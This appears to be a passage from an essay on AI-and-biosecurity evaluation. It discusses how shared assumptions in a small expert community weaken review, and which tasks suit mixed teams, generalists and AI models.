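Teams and AI models can both help a few translators support more work, but if those translators all think alike, their mistakes will affect more work too. People who work on AI and biology often know one another. SecureBio wrote the best-known test of models' virology skills, helped to reanalyse the novice trial, trains fellows and proposes a national testing system. Moulange and Braithwaite, who are connected with the AIxBio fellowship, belonged to the same small group in Cambridge.

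Most young fields start this way, and there is nothing improper about it. But people who learned the subject from each other may share assumptions they no longer notice. They may also be reluctant to criticise a friend's work in public, and may depend on the same funders, who can influence which questions anyone studies.

Shared assumptions make review less effective. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If their lapses all come from the same false belief, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers will catch nothing that the first one missed.

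Scenario exercises can hide the problem. At a security conference in Munich, NTI ran an exercise in which a fictional extremist group used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people, and concluded that this was a plausible near-term risk. Such exercises are a good way to find out how governments would respond, but players have to accept the scenario the organisers choose, so the players' alarm is not independent evidence that such an attack is likely.

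The record so far doesn't suggest that these experts see only what they expect to see. Experts expected too much of AI before the novice trial, but the trial still reported a weak effect. AISI expected too little of models on its hardest cyber range. These errors went in both directions, although a few forecasts from different groups can't rule out a shared bias.

Outsiders aren't always better judges, because the people least connected to the circle may also know the least about recent models, as Moulange has found. An agency therefore has to give up either some independence or some up-to-date knowledge. It could get some of each by asking an established virologist or intelligence analyst to review a finding, with an AI specialist available to answer questions about the model.

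NTI wants national institutes to evaluate the safeguards that companies propose. The evaluators would then be independent of the companies, but not of one another if every institute recruits from the same few fellowships and research groups. Consulting AI models won't solve this problem if everyone uses the same two or three. A mistake in one popular model could mislead several teams at once, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation.

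### Which tasks each substitute suits

| Substitute | Suits | Poor choice for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed team | Long projects, such as building a test or reading transcripts | An emergency in which the members have only just met | Several successful cases and one experiment in a different kind of work |
| Generalist | Advising many organisations and deciding which specialist to call | Judging a disputed technical claim | Mostly argument |
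| AI model | Learning vocabulary, preparing questions and doing work that someone can check | Deciding whether something is dangerous when nobody can check the answer | Good for producing ideas, weak for judging risk |

The case for mixed teams is the strongest, because such teams have built radar, cyber ranges and better DNA screening. But some of them included people with expertise in both fields, so they don't prove that a team can do without such people. We can be fairly confident in generalists and AI models for the tasks in the second column, where mistakes usually do little harm and someone can correct them. There is much less reason to trust them with a decision like the one over Fable 5, which officials had to make quickly and with a great deal at stake.

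Researchers could compare the substitutes directly by planting mistakes in a report on a model's abilities, giving it to translators, mixed pairs, specialists with AI, and generalists, and counting how many mistakes each group missed. If each participant had to find a single mistake, they would need roughly 220 people or pairs in each group to reliably detect a gap as large as 50% against 37%. Finding 220 translators would be difficult, so the researchers would have to use fewer people and plant many mistakes in each report.
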